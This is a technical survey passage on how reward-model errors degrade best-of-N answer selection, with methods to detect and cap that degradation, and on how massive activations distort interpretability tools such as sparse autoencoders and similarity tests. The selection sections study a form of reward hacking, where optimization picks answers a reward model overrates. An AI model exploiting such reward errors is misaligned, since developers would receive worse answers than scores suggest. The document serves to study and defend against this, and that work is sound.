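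The developer needs outside evidence about quality to detect an error that the reward models share, but that evidence has errors too. If a stronger judge is the reference, its random mistakes look exactly like an error common to every reward model. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two references whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. They compute each reward model's apparent errors against both references and take the covariance between the two sets, which cancels out the references' own mistakes on average. Two closely related language models would be unsuitable as references because they may share mistakes.

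## Choosing the best of many sampled answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model against it. In best-of-N selection, the language model samples N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization. But the maximum of N scores, like the mean, is sensitive to a single outlier, so one badly overrated answer is enough to determine the result.

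### Only the top of the ranking matters

An answer's position $u$ is its rank by score among all the answers a model might give to a prompt, scaled from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The chance that all N sampled answers fall below position $u$ is $u^N$. With N = 64, the chance that none comes from the top 1% is $0.99^{64}=0.53$, so the highest-scoring answer comes from the top 1% in 47% of cases. With N = 4, this happens in only 4% of cases.

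Now let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of the answers at position $u$. The expected quality of the winner is

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

a weighted average whose weights shift toward the top of the ranking as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take this identity from earlier work and use it to determine when sampling more answers does harm.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers by score, and 30% of the answers in the lower half are correct, 70% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and only 20% of those in the top 1%. A random answer is correct 49.5% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 6 answers (best-of-6) raises this to 66%, but best-of-64 lowers it to 46% and best-of-256 to 24%. An ordinary test of how often the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one would barely reveal the flaw. If scores are unrelated to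 correctness within each of the three bands, the result is 69%, compared with 70% if the top 1% were as good as the answers just below it.

An extra answer matters only if it beats the current best, and the quality then changes by the difference in $Q$ between the two positions. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that $V_N$ never has more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ rises and then falls, as in the example, $V_N$ has a single peak, so once adding an answer stops helping, adding more never helps.

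The formula uses each answer's position in the ranking, not its score. Passing every reward through a bounded, increasing function can protect policy training, but it has no effect here because the same answer still has the highest score. Clipping helps only if it creates ties. In the example, clipping scores at the 90th percentile would make best-of-64 choose at random among the sampled answers in the top tenth, raising its accuracy from 46% to 65%. Clipping at the 99th percentile would change nothing.

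### How the error's tail shapes the result

Gui and colleagues next assume that the score is the true quality, which has an upper and a lower limit, plus an independent error. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest are bad, with a quality of 0. An answer with a score of 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The probability that it is good depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

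| Distribution of the error | Chance that an answer scoring 3 is good | Scoring 5 | Scoring 10 | Limit for extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 on good answers and 1.5 on bad ones | 60% | 12% | below 0.001% | 0% |

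With normal (Gaussian) errors, each extra unit of error is less likely than the one before, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of quality. Best-of-N therefore keeps improving as N grows, but the improvement can be very slow. If quality varies continuously up to its maximum, halving the remaining gap to that maximum eventually requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 answers to 100 million.

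The tails of a Laplace distribution fall exponentially, so errors become rarer by the same factor, here 2.7, with each extra unit of size. When errors follow this distribution, the quality of the answer chosen by best-of-N levels off as N grows, above that of the average answer but below that of the best.

With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 1,001 is almost as likely as one of 1,000, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. As N grows, the quality of the answer chosen by best-of-N rises at first, then falls back to that of a random answer. This is the selection counterpart of catastrophic Goodhart. For the t-distribution in the table, accuracy peaks at 11 answers. Tripling the size of the errors mainly lowers the peak, which stays at 11.

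The last row uses the same two distributions as the previous section's example of correct and wrong answers. When errors are largest on bad answers, as they are there, best-of-N can do worse than random choice even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

A rare fault can stay hidden until N is large. If a flaw affects only the top 0.1% of the ranking, best-of-32 has a 3% chance of selecting from that region, and best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance. Gui and colleagues prove that results up to any particular N cannot rule out a later decline, and that mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normal ones eventually makes best-of-N no better than an average answer as N grows.

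### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of error distribution, distribution of true quality, and correlation between score and quality, drawing 20,000 sets of 512 answers for each. Of the 54 combinations with uniformly distributed quality, all 24 with t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom showed a clear decline in quality. Normal and Laplace errors never produced one. With t-distributed errors of 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

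A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. The loss between the peak and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality.

In 12 further combinations, the errors were normally distributed, but their size depended on the answer's quality. The quality of the selected answer kept rising in all six cases where errors were largest on good answers. It clearly fell in four of the six where errors were largest on bad answers, by as much as 1.94 standard deviations, which left the selected answer worse than a random choice. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked the better of two answers higher 83% of the time, so a good score on ordinary ranking tests doesn't rule out this failure.

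### Tests on math and code

To test real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and to each test question in GSM8K. Four reward models scored the same answers with or without the question. With the question, none showed a statistically clear decline on either dataset.

When reward models scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the question, the accuracy of the answers chosen by one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The share of correct answers among the 1% it scored highest went from 5.4 points above the overall share to 3.1 points below it.

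The missing question may not have been the cause, because the answer-only test also moved the answer into the user's message, where the question normally goes. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual layout and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", accuracy peaked at N = 96 and then fell by only 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The format of the input may therefore matter as much as its content.

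Gui and colleagues ran their broadest test on PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models, covering math, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, which gave 65 pairs of model and task. For each pair, they computed the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the top four of the 32 minus the share among all 32. It was negative in six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

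| Reward model on MBPP+ | How often a correct program outscores a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost between the best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Four of these reward models rank wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, so the best choice for them is N = 1, which means not using the reward model. One of the four is Starling-7B, whose scores on ordinary answers from Llama looked approximately normal to Kwa and colleagues. A light-tailed score distribution on one set of prompts evidently does not make a reward model safe to use on another.

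The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to contain valid code and a description of the function, but less likely to include examples or checks. These differences don't prove that the reward models favored polish. The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, so a developer who changes the language model has to repeat the audit.

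### Capping the number of answers

Gui and colleagues turned the audit into a rule for choosing N:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, and compute the tail excess on one half.
2. If it is negative, find the N with the highest accuracy on that half, up to 32. Otherwise keep N = 32.
3. Measure the accuracy with this N on the other half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Compared with always using N = 32, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six pairs with a negative tail excess and 0.85 points across all 65 pairs. It recovered nearly all of the loss shown in the table for each of the six, although only four of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An alternative that picks randomly among all 32 answers, favoring those with higher ranks, did about equally well, gaining 9.2 points on the six pairs and 0.68 overall.

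The tail excess predicted well where a cap would help, but rank accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, was almost as good. The cap brought a clear gain in nine of 130 halves. The AUROC for predicting these cases was 0.983 for the tail excess and 0.972 for rank accuracy, a difference well within the margin of error. Rank accuracy may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a reward model is poor at a task. The tail excess also indicates which values of N are risky, since best-of-N mostly depends on the top 1/N of the ranking.

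### Selecting more cautiously

A developer can also keep N large and stop always choosing the top answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a method for this called inference-time pessimism. They assume rewards between 0 and some maximum, here 1, and write $\epsilon$ for the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

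$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt N\,\epsilon,$$

where $C$ is larger when the sampling model rarely gives the comparison policy's answers. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, which reduces the first term, but they also make it likelier that a badly overrated one is. With $\epsilon=0.05$, for example, the whole error could come from one answer in 100 that the reward model overrates by 0.5. Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of sampling at least one such answer. Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases where the loss really does grow in proportion to $\sqrt N$.

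Their alternative uses the chi-squared penalty from the previous section, but applies it when choosing an answer and leaves the weights alone:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(r-\lambda,0)/\beta$ over these answers is 1, where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution.
3. Sample new answers one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
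4. Return the first accepted answer. If none of the N new answers passes, return one more sample.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the cutoff is 0.65, and the method returns the top answer 70% of the time, the second-best 30% of the time and the others never. With $\beta=0.5$, the cutoff falls to 0.1, and the method returns the top answer 36% of the time. Best-of-N with a large N would return the top answer almost every time.

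Once N is large enough for the chosen $\beta$, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt C\,\epsilon+\beta C+\epsilon^2/\beta$, which does not depend on N. Performance can still decline from an early peak, but the shortfall stays within this bound. With the best $\beta$, the shortfall is proportional to $\epsilon$, and no method can do better in general. Best-of-N with the best N has a worst-case shortfall proportional to $\epsilon^{2/3}$. When $\epsilon=0.001$ and the other factors are 1, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. If no answer is much rarer under the sampling model than under the comparison policy, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as pessimism.

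The best $\beta$ depends on $\epsilon$ and $C$, which the developer usually doesn't know. In a test on GSM8K with a small reward model, Huang and colleagues found that as N increased, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and leveled off. They also found that tuning $\beta$ was important for good results.

### Adapting to each prompt with Best-of-Tails

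The right degree of caution may differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose it separately for each prompt from the scores alone. They rescale the scores so that the highest possible one is 1, and apply the Hill estimator to each answer's distance from that maximum:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}.$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $K$ is about $\sqrt N$. They convert the estimate into a number between 1 and 2, $\alpha=1+\hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts. Then they pick one of the N answers at random with weights

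$$w=\Big[1+(\alpha-1)\frac r\lambda\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed constant that sets how strongly the weights favor high scores. The weights grow exponentially with the score near $\alpha=1$ and linearly at $\alpha=2$. The exponential case is close to best-of-N when $\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda=0.1$, an answer scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 near $\alpha=1$, 2.9 times as likely at $\alpha=1.5$, and 1.8 times as likely at $\alpha=2$. A typical prompt has $\alpha=1.5$, so the method is almost as cautious on it as the linear rule at $\alpha=2$ would be.

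Hsu and colleagues present the linear rule as inference-time pessimism, but their formula omits the cutoff. In the example with five scores, their formula cannot give the top answer more than a third of the probability, whereas the original method gave that answer 70% with $\beta=0.1$. If they used this formula as the baseline in their experiments, they compared Best-of-Tails with a weaker method than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

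The experiments covered GSM8K, college math and chemistry questions, and competition math, with three small language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 sampled answers. On everyday instructions, scores from a separate reward model served as a proxy for true quality. Best-of-N often improved and then declined, while the pessimistic baseline leveled off early. Best-of-Tails beat both in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a Gemma reward model on competition math, but in others it only matched best-of-N or the pessimistic baseline. Hsu and colleagues report these results as curves without a table, so the typical gain is hard to judge.

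The paper acknowledges that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers. Its relative error is about $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of top rewards used in the estimate. That is 35% with 64 answers ($K = 8$) and 18% with 1,024 ($K = 32$). The estimate can also be inaccurate when the reward distribution has several peaks.

### A different meaning of "heavy tail"

In Best-of-Tails, a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to a fixed maximum. In the model behind the estimate, a share $u^{1/\kappa}$ of answers score within $u$ of the maximum. With $\kappa=2$, which counts as heavy, 32% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, while with $\kappa=0.25$, which counts as light, only one in 10,000 does. A heavy tail in the usual sense means that rare scores lie far above the rest, which is impossible when scores have a fixed maximum. Advice to be cautious when tails are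 heavy therefore refers to different situations in Best-of-Tails and in work that uses the usual definition.

The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum. With a threshold score of 8, a score of 9 adds $\log 2=0.69$ to the sum when the maximum is 10, but only 0.09 when it is 20. A learned reward model usually has no fixed maximum, so the developer has to choose one. And because $\kappa_0$ is the median, about half the prompts get an $\alpha$ above 1.5 no matter how reliable the reward model is.

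### Whether scores alone are enough

Gui and colleagues argue that the distribution of scores cannot show whether the top answers are good, because two reward models can produce exactly the same scores while one ranks correct answers highest and the other ranks wrong ones highest. The difference lies in the ratio of correct to wrong answers among the highest scores, which can't be measured without correctness labels. In their PPE test, the spread of the top scores predicted where a cap would help with an AUROC of 0.355, worse than guessing. The test did not use the Hill estimate from Best-of-Tails, so it doesn't evaluate that method directly.

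The reasons for using scores alone are mainly practical. Many tasks have no answer key, and even when one exists, the developer won't have labels for each new prompt. A label-based cap is also an average over prompts, so it can be too strict for some and too loose for others.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* takes a position between the two. It argues that a heavy tail in the overall scores can be harmless if correct answers dominate it, but tries to separate correct from wrong answers without labels. The method fits two normal distributions to the scores for a prompt and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other has a larger standard deviation, the method computes $g$, the difference between the means divided by the difference between the standard deviations, and stops sampling at about $n^*=e^{g^2/2}$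 answers, but never before 32. For means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $g$ is 2 and $n^*$ is about 7, so the minimum of 32 applies. With a reward model especially prone to overrating wrong answers, this rule improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-N got worse with more samples, and it saved computation. It did not improve accuracy where best-of-N kept improving. The rule would probably fail for the four reward models that usually ranked wrong programs above correct ones, because the distribution with the higher mean would tend to contain the wrong answers.

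Nobody has run a controlled comparison of the label-based cap with Best-of-Tails or inference-time pessimism. Gui and colleagues could not include either in their PPE test, because the public scores have no fixed maximum and the dataset lacks the answer probabilities they considered necessary for pessimism.

A developer choosing between these methods could answer the main question with a small labeled sample. Judging 200 top-scoring answers and 200 random ones, each to a different prompt, would measure the difference in accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This would be enough to detect failures as large as those of Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B on code, but not the smaller ones.

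## Measuring model activations that contain extreme values

The extreme values in a language model's activations appear on nearly every input, in the same few places, and many models stop working without them. Unlike many extreme rewards, they are usually not errors, but they can still ruin the measurements researchers use to study what a model represents.

### A few enormous entries

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activations" and loosely defines an activation entry as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the median size is about 0.2 and the largest is about 2,600. A short sentence produces about 40,000 entries at each layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive.

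Extreme activations occur in predictable positions. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they occur on the first token, punctuation marks, and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The extreme values appear suddenly in an early layer and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

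The massive entries also barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model's performance depends on these entries by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37% and made the perplexity infinite. Performance barely changed when they were set to their averages, or when an equal number of ordinary entries were set to zero. The massive entries therefore act as constant biases, which are fixed numbers the model adds regardless of the input. Later layers concentrate their attention on the tokens where these entries occur.

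*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 18 models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive entries set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
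| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm in any model, but replacing them with zeros had results that ranged from no effect to total collapse. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. One model, OLMo-2 7B, had no massive activations.

The definition works poorly for small models. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models through training. None had massive activations at the start. By the end, the largest entry was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model and 3,200 times the median in the 12-billion-parameter one. The smallest model also had a few dominant entries in fixed dimensions, but a cutoff of 100 would miss them.

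### What one entry does to a similarity score

Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Take two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries of variance 1. Their cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Now set one entry to 1,000 in both. That entry contributes 1,000,000 to the dot product and to each squared length, and the other 4,095 entries add only about 4,095 to each squared length, so

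$$\cos\approx\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000+4{,}095}\approx0.996.$$

If the other entries were exact opposites, the cosine would still be 0.992. It can only vary between 0.992 and 1, however similar or different those entries are.

Subtracting the average vector removes a constant like this, but it doesn't help when only some tokens have the extreme value. If one token in 100 has the entry of 1,000, that dimension has a variance of about 9,900, compared with 4,095 for all the others together. That is 71% of the total variance, so any method that finds the direction of greatest variance, including the spectral tests for backdoors, will pick out this dimension first.

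### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break activations into interpretable parts. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, usually several times as many as the activation has dimensions. For each activation $x$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b,$$

where $b$ is a bias vector, TopK keeps only the largest few positive values (often 64), and the columns of $D$ are the features. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as a language or a topic. They usually judge the result by the share of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained.

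Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that massive activations make this score far too flattering. Call the direction of greatest variance the dominant direction, and let $w$ be its share of the variance. The autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lies elsewhere, and

$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere}\approx\frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

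| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |

Across nine models, the error outside the dominant direction was between 3.3 and 891 times the reported error, with a median of 22 times. Qwen's autoencoder has the best reported score of these four, but it leaves the most unexplained outside that direction.

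Rankings of features also became less reliable. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened without it. They then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start and looked for the same features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because an autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. One feature can point straight along it, or two can tilt away from it on opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. If each tilts by 80 degrees, each needs a strength 2.9 times that of the signal, and removing one leaves an error of that same size. Such features look vital because removing one breaks the cancellation, but which pair the autoencoder uses depends on its random initialization.

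Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activation before passing it to the autoencoder, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in every other model. Researchers with a trained autoencoder can instead drop features that point partly along the dominant direction before ranking the rest, which worked almost as well.

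Features chosen with the corrected ranking are only somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's verb from "is" to "are" by editing the five top-ranked features. Correcting the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but the rate reached only 4% in Qwen and stayed at zero in Pythia-160M. Classifiers built on 20 features were about as accurate with the correction as without it.

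### Features that respond to length

Massive activations also make some activation vectors much longer than others. This affects a standard autoencoder's feature scores, because it scores each feature by its dot product with the activation vector. If two vectors point the same way and one is ten times as long, every feature scores ten times as high on the longer one. The difference in length has little effect on most current models, because they rescale each vector before it enters a layer.

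*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) replaced the dot product that an autoencoder uses to score features with $\|x\|^a\cos(x,w)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is the feature's direction and $a$ is learned in training. The score is the ordinary dot product when $a$ is 1 and doesn't depend on the vector's length when $a$ is 0. On Qwen3-8B, the learned value was 0.26. Autoencoders with either score explained about 77% of the variance, but the best single feature for each of eight classification tasks was right 80.8% of the time with the new score and 66.7% with the dot product. Most of the dot-product autoencoder's features had no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of those unmatched features' activity fell on the longest quarter of vectors.

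Naihin and Stambler also report that the standard autoencoder's reconstructions of those long vectors were 9.5 times as long as the originals. This is hard to reconcile with the 77%, because errors that large on the longest vectors should be many times the variance of the whole dataset. The two figures may describe different tokens. The classification results, averaged over three training runs, are more reliable evidence.

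The gain was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points. The new score did worse on sentiment, where length may carry useful information, and lost its advantage in the deep layers of three older models that rescale their activations differently. A language model rated individual features of the two kinds as about equally interpretable.

### A significance test that almost nothing can pass

Suppose a researcher finds that the direction separating refusals from compliance has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction for moral content. To tell whether 0.3 is unusual, they need to know how similar unrelated directions typically are. Comparing against uniformly random directions can make 0.3 look more unusual than it is, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A common solution is to draw random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the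 activations, which statisticians call a covariance-matched null.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that this test loses power in models with massive activations. A single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the random directions pointed largely along it and resembled one another. The 95th percentile of their pairwise cosines was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.26 for OLMo-3, where no dimension accounted for more than 1.4%. Two directions in Qwen would therefore need a cosine above 0.995 to count as related. The same dimension also inflates the observed cosines, including the 0.90 between two of Qwen's moral directions.

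Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, measured on tokens in similar positions and excluding those that attract most of the attention, and then recompute both the directions and the null. An alternative is to remove every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. The two methods can give different results. In one test of how much the refusal direction overlapped with moral content, standardizing gave an overlap of 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for unrelated controls, while removing dimensions gave 0.21 for refusal and about 0.5 for the controls, so the conclusion depended on the remedy. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at a different token or with a different prompt format, because no correction to the null can resolve the disagreement. At the last token before Llama's answer, for example, the outlier had almost no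 effect.

### Centering on the geometric median

The bias $b$ in an autoencoder is meant to subtract whatever all activations have in common. If it starts at zero and the activations are far from zero, many features never respond to any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated how many features die this way. A feature's score is the sum of a constant part, which comes from the average activation, and a part that varies with the input. If the constant part is very negative, no input can make the score positive, and the feature is dead.

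Let $\gamma$ be the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly chosen features tested on 100,000 tokens, the share that can never have a positive score is about

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. This is practically zero at $\gamma=1$, 20% at $\gamma=5$ and 39% at $\gamma=15$. Other features die because they never rank among the 64 highest. With 8,192 features and $\gamma=15$, the predicted total is 98%, which is what Simon and colleagues observed in the protein model AlphaFold3. Training can move the bias toward the average, but at high $\gamma$ most features were still dead after two million steps.

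Starting the bias at the center of the activations prevents this, and the remaining choice is how to define the center. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which describes OpenAI's method, uses the geometric median of a sample of activations. Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Start from the mean.
2. Measure the distance from the current estimate to each vector.
3. Average the vectors, giving each a weight of one divided by its distance.
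4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops moving.

In the example where one token in 100 has an entry of 1,000, the mean of that dimension is 10. Ordinary vectors are about 65 from the mean and extreme ones about 990, so each extreme vector gets about a fifteenth of the weight of an ordinary one. The first pass moves the estimate from 10 to 0.66, and later passes settle at 0.65. Simon and colleagues used 500 tokens. In 4,096 dimensions with unit variance, the center estimated from a sample of that size has a random error of about 2.9, which is small compared with the typical distance of 64.

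In 15 of the 19 models they compared, the mean and the geometric median were nearly the same. In the other four, a few very long vectors made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The table gives the share of dead features before training, at the layer where the choice mattered most.

| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
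| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four affected models, centering on the mean was worse than not centering at all. Trimmed means and the coordinate-wise median gave essentially the same results as the geometric median, so the evidence favors robust centers in general more than the geometric median in particular. The affected models are two image models and two text encoders. Centering made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, which generate text.

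Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median because it needs no trimming fraction and because, they say, it is affine-equivariant. The second reason is wrong. An affine-equivariant estimate moves with the data under any shift, rotation or stretch, but the geometric median does so only under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a geometric median of (0, 0.58). Stretching the vertical axis tenfold moves the third point to (0, 10), but the geometric median stays at (0, 0.58) instead of moving to (0, 5.8), as affine equivariance would require. Researchers who rescale individual dimensions should therefore do so before computing the geometric median, because rescaling an earlier result gives a different center.

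Centering isn't always enough, even when the center is right. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were dead before training despite centering. Whitening, which equalizes the variance in all directions, reduced this to zero. Naihin and Stambler also started all their autoencoders from the geometric median, but the standard ones still learned many features that respond to length.

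### Dropping, rescaling and clipping

Other treatments work on different parts of the problem. The table applies them to the two versions of the 4,096-entry example.

| Treatment | Cosine of unrelated vectors, if every token has the entry of 1,000 | Variance share of that dimension, if one token in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 71% |
| Subtract the center | 0 | 71% |
| Drop the affected tokens | No tokens left | 0.02% |
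| Scale each vector to length 1 | 0.996 | 1% |
| Clip entries at ±10 | 0.02 | 0.05% |
| Standardize each dimension | 0 | 0.02% |

Dropping the first token is the simplest option, and it works if no other token carries massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that it lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Dropping unusually long vectors at any position is safer. For a set of public Qwen autoencoders, the error outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the reported error. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, the two errors were almost equal. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length gave about the same result.

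Scaling every vector to the same length keeps all the tokens and nearly closed the same gap for OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders. It helps less against a constant offset. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that this scaling left about 20% of features dead and that the autoencoder recovered fewer known biological concepts than with no treatment.

Clipping handles both versions of the example, but it changes the relative sizes of the entries in the affected vectors. Clipping the entry of 1,000 to 10 reduces its share of the vector's squared length from 99.6% to 2.4%. The dimensions of real activations also differ in scale, so a cutoff that is harmless in one may remove ordinary variation in another.

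Standardizing has a similar problem. If the standard deviation includes the extreme tokens, it is about 100 in the affected dimension, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation there a hundredfold. Whitening can also give too much weight to directions with little variance. On Qwen, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, about as much as Delisle and Tan's own remedy, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

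### Artifact or working part?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are necessary for the computation or a side effect of how these models are built. The best evidence that they are a side effect is that GPT-2 developed none when Sun and colleagues trained it with explicit bias terms in its attention layers. However, Owen and colleagues found that these terms don't prevent massive activations in every architecture.

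If a trained model collapses when its massive activations are set to zero, it depends on them, but a model trained differently might not. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, therefore trained models designed not to need them. In an ordinary model, every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector, which holds both intermediate results and the final output. Vemula split it into a scratch vector that layers can overwrite and a protected vector that alone determines the output. If massive activations exist only because one vector serves both purposes, the protected vector should not contain any.

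The protected vector contained a similar outlier in models of both 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the vector's strongest dimension was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model. It was also 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average. Vemula had trained this model with a light penalty for writing to the protected vector, and a penalty six times as strong raised that last ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model needs the outlier and rebuilds it wherever it reads its answer from.

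The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The protected vector receives its content from the scratch vector through a map that initially copies it exactly, and the outlier was in the same dimension of both, so the model may have copied the outlier rather than rebuilt it. A fourth model with normalized attention had a small outlier that was weakest on the first token, and it predicted text equally well. Vemula trained each model only once, and even the ordinary models had outliers far below the usual threshold.

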